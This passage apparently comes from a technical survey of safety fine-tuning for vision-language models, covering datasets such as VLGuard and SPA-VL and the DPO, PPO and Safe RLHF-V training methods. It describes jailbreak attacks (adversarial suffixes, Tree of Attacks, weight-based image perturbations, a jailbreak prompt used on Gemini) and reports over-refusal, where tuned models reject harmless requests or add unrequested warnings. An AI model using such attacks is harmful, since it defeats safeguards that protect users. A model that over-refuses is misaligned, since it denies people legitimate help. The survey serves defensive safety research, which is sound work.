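In most VLGuard examples, the request is about the picture. But a user can also attach an irrelevant or noisy picture to a harmful request. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested both at once in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*. They paired images with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and counted an attack as successful if an automatic classifier scored the reply above 0.5 for toxicity. Adding slight random noise to the images raised the attack success rate on InternVL2-8B from 50.5% to 57.2%.

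Wang and colleagues' dataset, Robust-VLGuard, contains 2,000 safety examples. Half come from VLGuard, and the other half were originally text-only examples from Bianchi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues added random photographs to 500 of the text-only examples. They also included 4,467 ordinary questions on subjects such as charts, general knowledge and spatial relations. Many of the original answers to these questions were only a few words long, so they had GPT-4V expand them to keep the model from learning to give very short answers.

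Wang and colleagues added noise to 70% of the images during training and applied LoRA only to the vision encoder. Training only the encoder limits what the model can learn. In assistants like these, the encoder processes the image without access to the question, so it produces the same vectors whether the request is harmless or harmful. Training it can make images in general less likely to suppress the backbone's refusals, but only the backbone can distinguish between the two requests, and it is left unchanged. A typed request with no image never passes through the encoder, so the 500 text-only examples could not have had any effect unless the researchers supplied a placeholder image.

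After training on Robust-VLGuard, InternVL2-8B's attack success rate fell to 29.9% with clean images and 34.5% with noisy ones. VLGuard did slightly better on clean images, at 27.7%, and worse on noisy ones, at 39.9%. The two datasets differed more in their effect on usefulness. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, the model scored 59.9 before training, 56.2 after Robust-VLGuard and 42.9 after VLGuard. The datasets differ in their ordinary questions as well as their safety data, so the longer GPT-4V answers may explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues found that raising the share of safety examples lowered attack success but somewhat reduced usefulness, and they settled on two ordinary examples for each safety example.

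### Is a few thousand enough?

| Dataset | Size | Source of images | Who wrote the answers | What the answers teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | About 3,000 pairs on 2,000 images | Five existing collections | GPT-4V | Refuse and then explain, or answer a harmless request |
| MIS | About 4,000 examples with two images each | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | InternVL2.5-78B | Describe the images, explain the risk, then respond safely |
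| Think-in-Safety | 4,394 examples (stated total) | VLGuard and SPA-VL | DeepSeek-R1 for the thinking; mostly the original datasets for the answers | Deliberate under written rules, then answer or refuse |
| Robust-VLGuard | 2,000 safety and 4,467 ordinary examples | VLGuard, COCO photographs and general question sets | Mostly GPT-4V; Bianchi and colleagues for half of the safety examples | Refuse even when the image is noisy or irrelevant |

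Comparison with SPA-VL gives little reason to think that VLGuard's main problem is having too few examples. SPA-VL has 100,788 preference samples, over thirty times as many examples as VLGuard. When Lou and colleagues trained R1-Onevision on each dataset, SPA-VL gave better results on FigStep but worse results on MM-SafetyBench. They used a preference method for SPA-VL and ordinary supervised fine-tuning for VLGuard, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

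The choice of model seems to matter more. After training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered none of the FigStep questions, and InternVL2.5-8B's rate of harmful answers also fell to zero in Ding and colleagues' tests. But R1-Onevision gave harmful answers to 37% of the questions after the same training, and LLaVA-CoT to 63%. Training on MIS cut the rate to 0.6% on InternVL2.5-8B but left it at 68% on R1-Onevision. Part of the gap may come from differences in training and evaluation, because Lou and colleagues used a light LoRA update, Ding and colleagues changed every weight in the backbone and projector, and the two groups used different judges. Even so, a few thousand examples can nearly eliminate an attack on one assistant and leave another highly vulnerable to it.

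Newer datasets are larger and record more than refusals. *HoliSafe* (2026) has 10,215 training examples, each with a label for the safety of the image, and its training recipe mixes them about evenly with ordinary examples. *SafeAtlas-VL* provides a million safety annotations on 594,487 images, with five levels of severity instead of a yes-or-no label, so annotators can mark borderline cases as borderline. It is designed for moderation, so its labels classify images, requests and responses, and a developer would still need to write the answers an assistant should learn.

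### Labels written by other models

All four datasets in the table rely on other models for much of their text, mainly because careful human writing is expensive, but these models make mistakes. When one of VLGuard's creators judged 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's labels, the two disagreed on 19. Of the 50 that GPT-4 had labeled safe, the human considered 11 unsafe, and of the 50 it had labeled unsafe, the human considered 8 safe. Zong and colleagues regard this as broad agreement, which it may be for a subject with many borderline cases. But if a similar share of the training labels is wrong, a model trained on VLGuard learns from several hundred mislabeled examples.

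A model fine-tuned on another model's responses also picks up that model's habits. One VLGuard response refuses to give personal details "due to our usage policy". The policy is OpenAI's, so a university's LLaVA model trained on that response could cite rules its developers never adopted.

InternVL2.5-78B wrote the safety answers in the MIS training set, though it did very badly on the MIS test itself. When asked the questions directly, it had attack success rates of 86% on the easier part and 87% on the harder one. It could write safe answers for the training set because Ding and colleagues' prompt told it to look for the risk in each request. This is a sensible way to get good answers from a mediocre teacher, but all 4,000 safety examples contain a risk, so the student model gets no examples of checking for danger and finding none. The effect is visible in its MSSBench answer to a question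 about improving a tennis grip, asked with a photograph of a child holding a racket. The trained model gave sound advice but added that the child should wear knee pads and wrist guards. Its refusal rate on the harmless requests in MOSSBench rose from 6% to 20%. Training on VLGuard raised it to 87%, so the reasoned answers in MIS are still a large improvement.

### What counts as safe

The datasets also differ on which requests an assistant should refuse. VLGuard classes tailored medical advice as a risky behavior, and its answer to the ear-ringing advertisement refuses and then suggests seeing a professional. Under the rules that Lou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a health question can call for a careful answer. Their filter discards an example if the thinking and the existing answer differ on whether to refuse, so it would remove some conflicts between the old policy and the new one from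 the data.

A developer who combines datasets may therefore train a model to refuse a request in one example and answer a very similar one in the next. When preparing the data for SafeGRPO, Rong and colleagues found that the label "safe" was used inconsistently in VLGuard and SPA-VL, so they relabelled the examples with their three separate labels. Relabelling removes one source of confusion, but it can't settle whether an assistant should give medical advice at all. Someone has to make that policy decision before the labelling starts.

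## Adding safety examples during visual training or afterwards

A developer can add a safety dataset like VLGuard during visual training (mixed fine-tuning) or fine-tune a finished assistant on it (post-hoc fine-tuning). Zong and colleagues tried both with the same safety data. The results on LLaVA-1.5 were so close that cost and access to the original training data are better reasons than safety for choosing between the two.

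### One objective for both recipes

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write safety fine-tuning as a single problem:

minimise over θ: ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The unsafe set Dᵤ contains harmful requests and their images, usually with refusals as the answers. The retain set Dᵣ contains ordinary requests with helpful answers. The two ℓ terms are the losses on those sets. In supervised fine-tuning, both are the usual loss on the words of the answer.

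The weight γ ≥ 0 sets how much the ordinary examples count. If γ is zero, the objective doesn't reward helpful answers, so a model that refused everything could minimize it. If γ is very high, the refusals would hardly count.

A developer who simply pools the two kinds of example sets γ without ever picking a number. Suppose the pool has Nᵤ unsafe examples and Nᵣ ordinary ones, and every example counts equally. The average loss is then

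(Nᵤ ℓᵤ + Nᵣ ℓᵣ) / (Nᵤ + Nᵣ)

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum is, so this is equivalent to minimising ℓᵤ + (Nᵣ/Nᵤ) ℓᵣ. The weight γ is therefore Nᵣ/Nᵤ, the number of ordinary examples for each unsafe one.

VLGuard contains about 2,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. For post-hoc training, Zong and colleagues added 5,000 examples drawn at random from the assistant's original training data. For mixed training, they put VLGuard into the whole of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, where it made up 0.3% of the total. If that figure refers to VLGuard's 2,000 images, the total is about 670,000. The implied weights are very different:

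| Training data | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard alone | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Post-hoc: VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Mixed: VLGuard in the full LLaVA-1.5 data | 2,000 | About 670,000 | About 330 |

Later projects have chosen weights near the low end. *SafeCoT* (2025) uses equal amounts of safety and general data (γ = 1), and HoliSafe also uses about half of each.

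### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2

Mixed training still produced refusals, even though it gave ordinary examples about a hundred times the weight. The table gives the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered when all the backbone's parameters were trainable.

| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, unsafe images | 72.62 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| VLGuard, safe images with unsafe instructions | 87.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
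| FigStep | 90.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, plain | 6.45 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| AdvBench, with suffix | 78.27 | 13.08 | 10.58 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 26.50 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| XSTest, safe prompts (higher is better) | 91.20 | 80.80 | 82.40 |

On unsafe images, the two recipes' results differ by about three of the 442 test images. Both models still answered more than one in ten AdvBench instructions when the suffix was attached. This is a weakness because anyone can type the suffix, but the rate is far below Vicuna-7B's 69%.

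The XSTest results are the most encouraging. Before safety fine-tuning, LLaVA's answer rate was about 65 points higher on safe prompts than on unsafe ones, the same gap as Vicuna-7B's. Safety fine-tuning widened the gap to 75 points when done after visual training and 78 points when mixed into it. Both tuned models also answered more of the safe prompts and fewer of the unsafe ones than Vicuna-7B did, so on this test the training did more than make the assistant cautious again.

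Zong and colleagues ran the same comparison on five set-ups: LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes, each with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and MiniGPT-v2 with LoRA. In all five, models given mixed training answered more of the safe XSTest prompts than those trained post hoc, by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The post-hoc models resisted the suffix slightly better in three of the five. MiniGPT-v2 was harder to fix with either method and still answered 12% of requests with unsafe images after post-hoc training and 10% after mixed training.

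A 0.3% share is enough, probably because safety and visual examples seldom conflict. Training on a question about the colour of a bus does not push the model to unlearn a refusal to write a hateful caption, so adding more such questions does little harm. Mixed training also starts with a backbone whose refusals are largely intact and regularly reinforces them, while post-hoc training has to restore refusals that visual training has already weakened. Zong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

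The safety examples helped less against stronger attacks. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until the target complies. The attack succeeded on 62% of prompts against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% against the post-hoc model and 20% against the mixed model.

Another attack uses the model's weights to compute small changes to an image that make toxic replies more likely. With an ordinary image, prompts chosen to provoke toxicity drew toxic replies 39% of the time from the original model, 15% from the post-hoc model and 19% from the mixed model. The altered image raised those rates to 49%, 38% and 42%. An attacker with the weights can therefore undo most of the benefit, and an open model's weights are available to anyone.

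### What human raters preferred

Automatic scores can miss that a model has become curt or evasive, so Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare answers from before and after safety tuning. The comparison used 30 requests from each part of the VLGuard test set. The raters did not know which model had written which answer, and they had to pick one of the two.

| Model | Harmless requests | Safe images, unsafe instructions | Unsafe images |
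|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | 55.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 50.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 51.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 42.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 52.0 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 46.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Each number is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the tuned model to the same model before tuning. On harmful requests, they preferred the tuned models too strongly for chance to explain. On harmless requests, a result near 50% means the raters saw no consistent difference, which Zong and colleagues take as evidence that the answers stayed as good as before.

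Thirty requests are too few to establish that. A model could really be 10 points worse and still score close to 50% by chance, and the larger mixed model's 42% could reflect chance or a modest loss of quality. The harmless requests were also plain questions about plain images, so they did not test whether a model had started to refuse questions that merely sound dangerous.

### Why ordinary examples are needed

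XSTest is more useful for that. Zong and colleagues repeated the post-hoc training of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different ordinary data. The first three columns give the percentage of requests answered, and the last gives the average score on two visual question sets, ScienceQA and VizWiz.

| Training data | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | VLGuard, unsafe images | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
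| None (original model) | 91.2 | 26.5 | 72.6 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 Alpaca examples | 81.1 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 61.5 |

After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts, rejecting any that contained an alarming word. Its score on visual questions did not fall, so standard ability tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

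VLGuard's own harmless questions did not prevent this, although they make up a third of the dataset. They ask about things like a facial expression in a photograph, and few resemble harmless requests that contain a violent verb. Adding the extra 5,000 examples restored about 98 of the 250 safe answers, but the model then failed to refuse 12 of the 200 unsafe prompts. The model trained on VLGuard alone had refused all 200.

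The recovery is large, but its exact size is a little uncertain. Zong and colleagues say they used LoRA for these tests, but the safety scores in the row with LLaVA examples are identical to those of their fully fine-tuned model. That row lists 80.8% of safe prompts answered, whereas their LoRA model answered 77.2%.

Alpaca, a set of instructions with no images, worked about as well as LLaVA's own data. This helps anyone who can't get the original training data, but XSTest has no images either, so it can't show whether the model refuses too many requests with images. In the Alpaca version, every image in safety training came from VLGuard, where two in three requests end in a refusal. That could make the model more likely to refuse requests with images, as some newer models are. Its steady score on visual questions from ScienceQA and VizWiz shows that it didn't refuse images in general, but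 those benchmarks aren't designed to include sensitive-sounding requests. Ordinary examples with images seem safer, and they need not come from the original data. *SafeCoT*, for instance, takes its general examples from the public ShareGPT4V collection.

### How many safety examples

Zong and colleagues varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples while keeping the ordinary data constant. The model answered most of the safe XSTest prompts at every amount.

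LLaVA needed only a few safety examples to refuse plain instructions, but many to resist the suffix. This makes sense because its backbone, Vicuna-7B, already refused nearly all the plain instructions, so a few examples could serve as a reminder. Vicuna-7B gave in to the suffix most of the time, so LLaVA had to learn to resist it almost from nothing.

The test doesn't separate the effect of adding safety examples from the effect of increasing their share of the training data. Because the amount of ordinary data stayed constant, going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples also cut the number of ordinary examples per safety example from 50 to 2.5 (assuming the usual 5,000 ordinary examples). Some of the added resistance may come from the heavier emphasis on refusing. Repeating the same 100 safety examples more often during training would have helped separate the two effects.

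### Which recipe a developer can use

Post-hoc training takes very little compute. Zong and colleagues needed less than an hour on two A100 data-centre GPUs to update the full LLaVA-1.5-7B model, and even less with LoRA. They trained on about 8,000 examples three times in batches of 128, or fewer than 190 weight updates.

One pass through 670,000 examples takes about 5,200 updates at the same batch size. For a company that is about to run visual training anyway, mixing in safety examples adds only 0.3% to the data and so very little training. Someone with a finished assistant would have to repeat the whole stage, and that stage has become much longer. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised stage of 30,000 updates, each on 128 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

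Mixed training also requires the original data, which outsiders often don't have. According to Clark and colleagues, developers of the strongest open-weight models either train them on the outputs of closed models or withhold the training data or recipe. A hospital that downloads such a model can't add safety examples to the completed training, but it can still train the model post-hoc on VLGuard and some ordinary public data.

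Post-hoc training is also the practical choice when a developer finds a safety gap after release or changes its policy on a topic such as medical advice. Mixed training is the better default for a team that is building an assistant and controls the data, because it has a small but consistent advantage on harmless prompts. A team can use both methods, though Zong and colleagues did not try both on one model.

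These results are from 2024 and the assistants tested are now old, but the post-hoc recipe is still in use. *DailySafe* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on VLGuard with three passes and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the settings Zong and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning of LLaVA. However, the amount of refusal training that suited LLaVA may be too much for a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Rong and colleagues saw over-refusal after tuning a small Qwen3-VL model on VLGuard, which points to this risk.

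### Where current open models add safety data

The companies that build today's open models have the data and computing power for mixed training, but they disclose little in their technical reports about what they do.

The clearest statement is in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work. It lists "safety alignment" as part of a supervised fine-tuning mix that also includes general conversation, code, image understanding and tool use. It doesn't give the amounts or specify whether the safety examples include images. Reinforcement learning and a round of distillation follow supervised fine-tuning, and either could strengthen or weaken what the safety examples taught.

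The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning on about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text-only. A filter removes request-answer pairs that could generate harmful content. Later, reinforcement learning rewards the model for following instructions and for being helpful, accurate and appropriate in style. The report's description of training mentions no safety dataset or refusal training.

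Filtering removes bad examples but doesn't supply good ones, so it can't replace adding safety examples during or after visual training. When Zong and colleagues cleaned LLaVA's data, the model regained only some of its refusals. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% of typed harmful requests in tests by Li and colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether it inherited those refusals from the Qwen3 language model, copied them from the stronger models used for distillation, or learnt them from data that the Qwen3-VL report leaves out.

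Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) is similar. The team filtered unsafe material from the data both before and after the model learnt to follow instructions. It also included examples of refusals, but their purpose was to stop the model from inventing facts. For harmful content, the report mentions "train-time mitigations" that align the models with Google's policies, but doesn't describe or quantify them. It claims minimal policy violations on requests with images, with the separate safety filters switched off, and few unjustified refusals. Those are the right things to measure, but nobody could reproduce the training from this description.

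Molmo2 is the most open of the four. Clark and colleagues release the data, code and weights, and they list seven groups of training data, none of them for safety. The only text-only group, an instruction set called Tulu, makes up 9.1% of the supervised mixture and 10% of the earlier pre-training mixture, and its stated purpose is to preserve language ability. If the mixture includes examples that teach refusals, they are most likely in Tulu. Because everything is public, a researcher with enough computing power could add VLGuard to the mixture and rerun the 2024 comparison on a modern assistant.

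This secrecy makes it harder to study the question that Zong and colleagues raised. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) attacked three generations of Gemma and found that Gemma 3, the first to accept images, was less safe than Gemma 2, while Gemma 4 was the safest of all. Visual training may have damaged Gemma 3's refusals, and Google may then have repaired them by adding safety data at some stage. The study had no access to the training details, so it could not confirm even that visual training caused the damage.

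## The case for preference and reward training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy one answer to each request. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a colleague's desk and asks how to read the colleague's messages unnoticed. A model trained on refusals learns to apologise, but it doesn't learn that an apology with a sensible suggestion is better than a bare one, or that step-by-step instructions are worse than both. Supporters of preference and reward training argue that a model has to learn which of several answers is better, because copied refusals can't teach it to balance harmlessness against helpfulness.

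Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA only to copy example answers, and their mixed training still widened the gap between how often it answered safe and unsafe XSTest prompts. It is more defensible to say that comparisons and scores teach the balance better and can correct the model's own answers.

### Direct preference optimization with images

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the simplest way to learn from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. Each training example is a preference pair: an image x, a question q, a chosen answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. The loss is

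L = −log σ( β [ log( p(a⁺ | x, q) / p₀(a⁺ | x, q) ) − log( p(a⁻ | x, q) / p₀(a⁻ | x, q) ) ] )

Here p is the model in training, and p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of p from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the reference.

Suppose β is 0.1. Partway through training, the log-ratio for the chosen answer is +2, so the model gives that answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio for the rejected answer is −3, so the model gives that answer about a twentieth of the probability that the reference model does. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

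The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 and −7 would also give a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer has become less likely. DPO therefore teaches a ranking but doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the better answer.

The formula comes from a goal that DPO shares with reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model. For the model that best meets this goal, r equals β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, and the model's own probabilities can replace a separate reward model.

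Both halves of the formula contain the same image. If the question alone shows which answer is better, the model can lower its loss without using the image. Whether it learns to use the image therefore depends heavily on how the developer builds the pairs.

### Proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a separate reward model. The developer trains this model on preference pairs by minimising −log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)), so that it scores the chosen answer a⁺ above the rejected answer a⁻. The assistant then writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and training makes answers that score better than expected more likely.

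*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of PPO for an assistant that takes images. Each score is reduced by a penalty if the assistant has drifted from its starting point. A value model predicts the assistant's score on the request, and the answer's advantage is the actual score minus the prediction. If the penalised score is 1.0 and the prediction was 0.4, the advantage is 0.6 and the answer becomes more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. With a limit of 0.2, for example, raising the probability of this answer brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than it was under the previous version of the model.

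In this set-up, the reward model receives the typed prompt and the answer but not the image. That suits the training data Bachu and colleagues used, which pairs harmful text with harmless pictures. But it could not detect when an attached photograph makes a polite question dangerous.

### How SPA-VL supplies the comparisons

Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL for both preference and reward training. Its training set has 93,258 preference pairs on 31,894 images, which they found in the public LAION-5B collection using six search terms for each of 53 types of harm. They removed images containing more than five words, so the harm is mostly in what the picture shows.

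Each image was meant to have three prompts. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote an easy question, which typically began with "what" or "how", a pattern that a model could learn to exploit. Gemini 1.0 Pro then turned the easy question into a harder question and a hard statement, using a jailbreak prompt meant to stop it from refusing.

The answers came from ten open models, Gemini, and Gemini with a jailbreak prompt, which Zhang and colleagues count as 12 models. The classifier MD-Judge rated 4% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers unsafe and 49% of the jailbroken Gemini's. The researchers sorted the 12 models into five groups by these rates and drew the two answers to each question from different groups.

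GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers kept a pair only if the two verdicts agreed. If GPT-4V declined to judge, Gemini judged instead. Human checkers reviewed 530 pairs for each type of prompt and agreed with 94% to 98% of the choices.

MD-Judge rated 11.7% of the chosen answers unsafe, or about 10,900. Some of those ratings may be wrong, but GPT-4V could also choose the less harmful of two harmful answers. Preference training on such a pair raises the probability of a harmful answer relative to a worse one. A model trained to copy the chosen answers would learn the harmful ones directly, so training on comparisons is probably the safer use of this data.

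MD-Judge rated 42% of the rejected answers in SPA-VL unsafe. The rejected answer was safe in most pairs, so GPT-4V must usually have preferred the other answer for another reason, such as helpfulness. SPA-VL is therefore as much about good answers as about refusals.

### What DPO and PPO achieved on SPA-VL

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on different numbers of pairs, for one pass through the data each time. The table gives percentages, and lower is safer for AdvBench with the suffix and for HarmEval. HelpEval is the share of questions on which GPT-4V preferred the trained model's answer to its own, counting only questions that both models answered safely.

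| Pairs | DPO, AdvBench suffix | DPO, HarmEval | DPO, HelpEval | PPO, AdvBench suffix | PPO, HarmEval | PPO, HelpEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 44.2 | – | 99.8 | 44.2 | – |
| 100 | 99.6 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 98.9 | 43.4 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 96.7 | 26.0 | 35.7 | 98.5 | 41.9 | 28.6 |
| 5,000 | 40.0 | 1.9 | 42.9 | 85.8 | 10.2 | 48.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 40.9 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 67.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 52.1 |
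| 90,000 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 50.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 71.0 |

With enough data, both methods nearly eliminated harmful answers on these tests. The average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 20.5% to 0.6% for DPO with 30,000 pairs and to 0.45% for PPO with 90,000. DPO also worked on two other assistants, including InternLM-XComposer-7B, where the rate fell from 16.2% to 1.0%.

DPO needed fewer preference pairs than PPO to make the model safe, while PPO did better on helpfulness. The PPO helpfulness scores were erratic, though, falling from 67.6% to 52.1% and then rising to 71.0% as the amount of data grew. GPT-4V also chose the answers in the training data, so a high score partly reflects that the model learnt to match the kind of answer GPT-4V selects.

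Neither method had much effect with 1,000 pairs, while Zong and colleagues found that a small number of copied refusals was enough for plainly worded requests. Gentler training may explain part of this difference, since Zhang and colleagues ran DPO for one pass at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with three passes at 10⁻⁵. Comparisons may also teach less effectively than written refusals when the model only needs to learn to refuse.

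Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 98% of AdvBench's plain instructions before training on SPA-VL, but Zong and colleagues found 6.5% for the same model and test. The choice of judge can't easily explain a gap that large, because human checkers agreed with almost all of Zhang and colleagues' AdvBench verdicts. A difference in prompt formatting seems more likely. The final rates are impressive either way, but the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of SPA-VL's effect. SPA-VL was also less effective when Lou and colleagues used it to train the reasoning model R1-Onevision.

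### Which pairs teach the most

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the answers need to come from many different models. They ran DPO on about 10,000 pairs at a time and changed which models had written the answers. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Source of the answers | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 32.5 | 65.4 | 9.7 |
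| Five relatively safe models | 14.8 | 35.0 | 6.6 |
| Five least safe models | 9.0 | 60.8 | 6.7 |
| All 12 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The model has few examples of what to avoid when nearly every answer is safe, and few good answers to prefer when most are unsafe. The full set has both kinds, but it also has more than twice as many sources as any other group, so the test can't separate the effect of contrasting safe and unsafe answers from the effect of more varied sources.

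The HarmEval results are less clear. Zhang and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 6.1% for the model trained on the full set in this comparison, but 0.4% in two others that seem to describe the same model. If 6.1% is correct, the model does slightly worse than the one trained on the five relatively safe sources, which has a rate of 4.5%.

Mixing the three types of prompt lowered the rate on MM-SafetyBench to 2.5%, compared with 3.7% to 3.9% for any single type. Training on hard statements alone gave slightly better resistance to the AdvBench suffix (5.0% against 6.5%), but that model gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of HarmEval, so a developer who tested only with the suffix would have chosen the wrong data.

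PPO was much less effective with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. With 30,000 pairs, the LoRA model still complied with 85% of the AdvBench instructions that included the suffix, compared with 3.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. The model trained using DPO with LoRA complied with none of them, but it gave unsafe answers to 14% of HarmEval.

### Separate signals for helpfulness and safety

A SPA-VL label combines judgements of helpfulness and safety. If one answer gives clear instructions for a crime and the other declines, the first is more helpful and the second is safer, but the annotator must still choose a single winner. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that one ranking can't represent both judgements well, so they label every pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety.

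Ji and colleagues' dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 types of harm. They collected images from the Yandex search engine and had an open model write eight prompts for each image. For each of about 32,000 prompts, they picked one model's answer at random and paired it with the most dissimilar answer from the other models. They also added some refusals from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, because the other models rarely wrote concise ones. The preference labels seem to come largely from GPT-4o, despite the "human feedback" in the paper's title. Ji and colleagues defend this choice by citing evidence that GPT-4o agrees well with human annotators.

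They also claim that the images matter more in BeaverTails-V than in SPA-VL. Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 4% of SPA-VL's questions without the image and 11% with it. On BeaverTails-V, the rate rose from 4% to 28%. The difference almost disappears on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where adding the image raised the rate by 19 points on SPA-VL and 22 on BeaverTails-V. The test also lacks a comparison with a blank image, which alone can make LLaVA less safe.

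Ji and colleagues train two models on the labels. The reward model R scores helpfulness, and the cost model C gives harmful answers a positive number and safe ones a negative number. The assistant then has to solve

maximise the average of R, subject to C ≤ 0

A standard technique turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ)

J_R and J_C are the average reward and cost of the assistant's answers, and θ is the assistant's weights. When the average cost is above the allowed level, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. When it is below that level, λ falls and training can focus on helpfulness.

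Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5, while a careful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5. With λ at 0, the detailed answer scores 2 and the careful one scores 1, so training favors the detailed answer. With λ at 2, the detailed answer scores 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the careful one scores 1 − 2 × (−0.5) = 2, so training favors the careful answer.

The constraint as written applies to every answer, but the algorithm adjusts λ using a moving average of the cost. A model could therefore satisfy the constraint in training while giving a few harmful answers, if many of its other answers are very safe.

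The cost model also makes mistakes, which carry over into the constraint. With 5,000 training pairs, it ranked only 54.5% of pairs correctly, close to chance, while the reward model ranked 82.2% correctly, so safety was evidently the harder of the two judgements to learn. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model ranked 80.4% correctly and classified about 90% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe.

Ji and colleagues found the training very unstable. When λ could grow freely, the model sometimes collapsed, so they capped λ. When they kept λ fixed on Qwen2-VL-7B, the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. With an adjustable λ, helpfulness and safety both ended at win rates of about 70% from every starting value they tried.

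### What the second signal buys

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change. The table gives win rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is for a model Ji and colleagues trained with DPO on the safety labels alone. VLSBench is another image-text safety test.

| Test questions | Safe RLHF-V, helpfulness | Safe RLHF-V, safety | Safety-only DPO, safety |
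|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 77.0 | 57.9 | 79.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 77.4 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| SPA-VL | 61.3 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| VLGuard | 79.3 | 85.2 | 91.0 |
| VLSBench | 81.4 | 61.1 | 66.7 |

Safe RLHF-V improved both helpfulness and safety on all five tests, and it did the same for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. This supports using separate signals for the two, especially since DPO on the helpfulness labels alone cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety win rate on BeaverTails-V to 23.5%. However, safety-only DPO did better on safety than Safe RLHF-V on every test in the table.

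These win rates are also a poor measure of how often the model gives harmful answers. Under the judge's instructions, a bare refusal scores 0 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, and a refusal with reasons and advice scores higher. In one example, a user asked how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. The original model replied that it couldn't assist. The trained model called manipulation unethical and suggested honest ways to influence people, and its answer won on both safety and helpfulness. An attack success rate would count both answers as safe, though most people would probably prefer the trained model's.

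### How SafeGRPO replaces the reward model with rules

DPO and PPO reward only the final answer. SafeGRPO, by Rong and colleagues, also rewards correct judgements the model makes on the way to that answer, using fixed rules. It is designed for models that reason in writing before they answer.

The method builds on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

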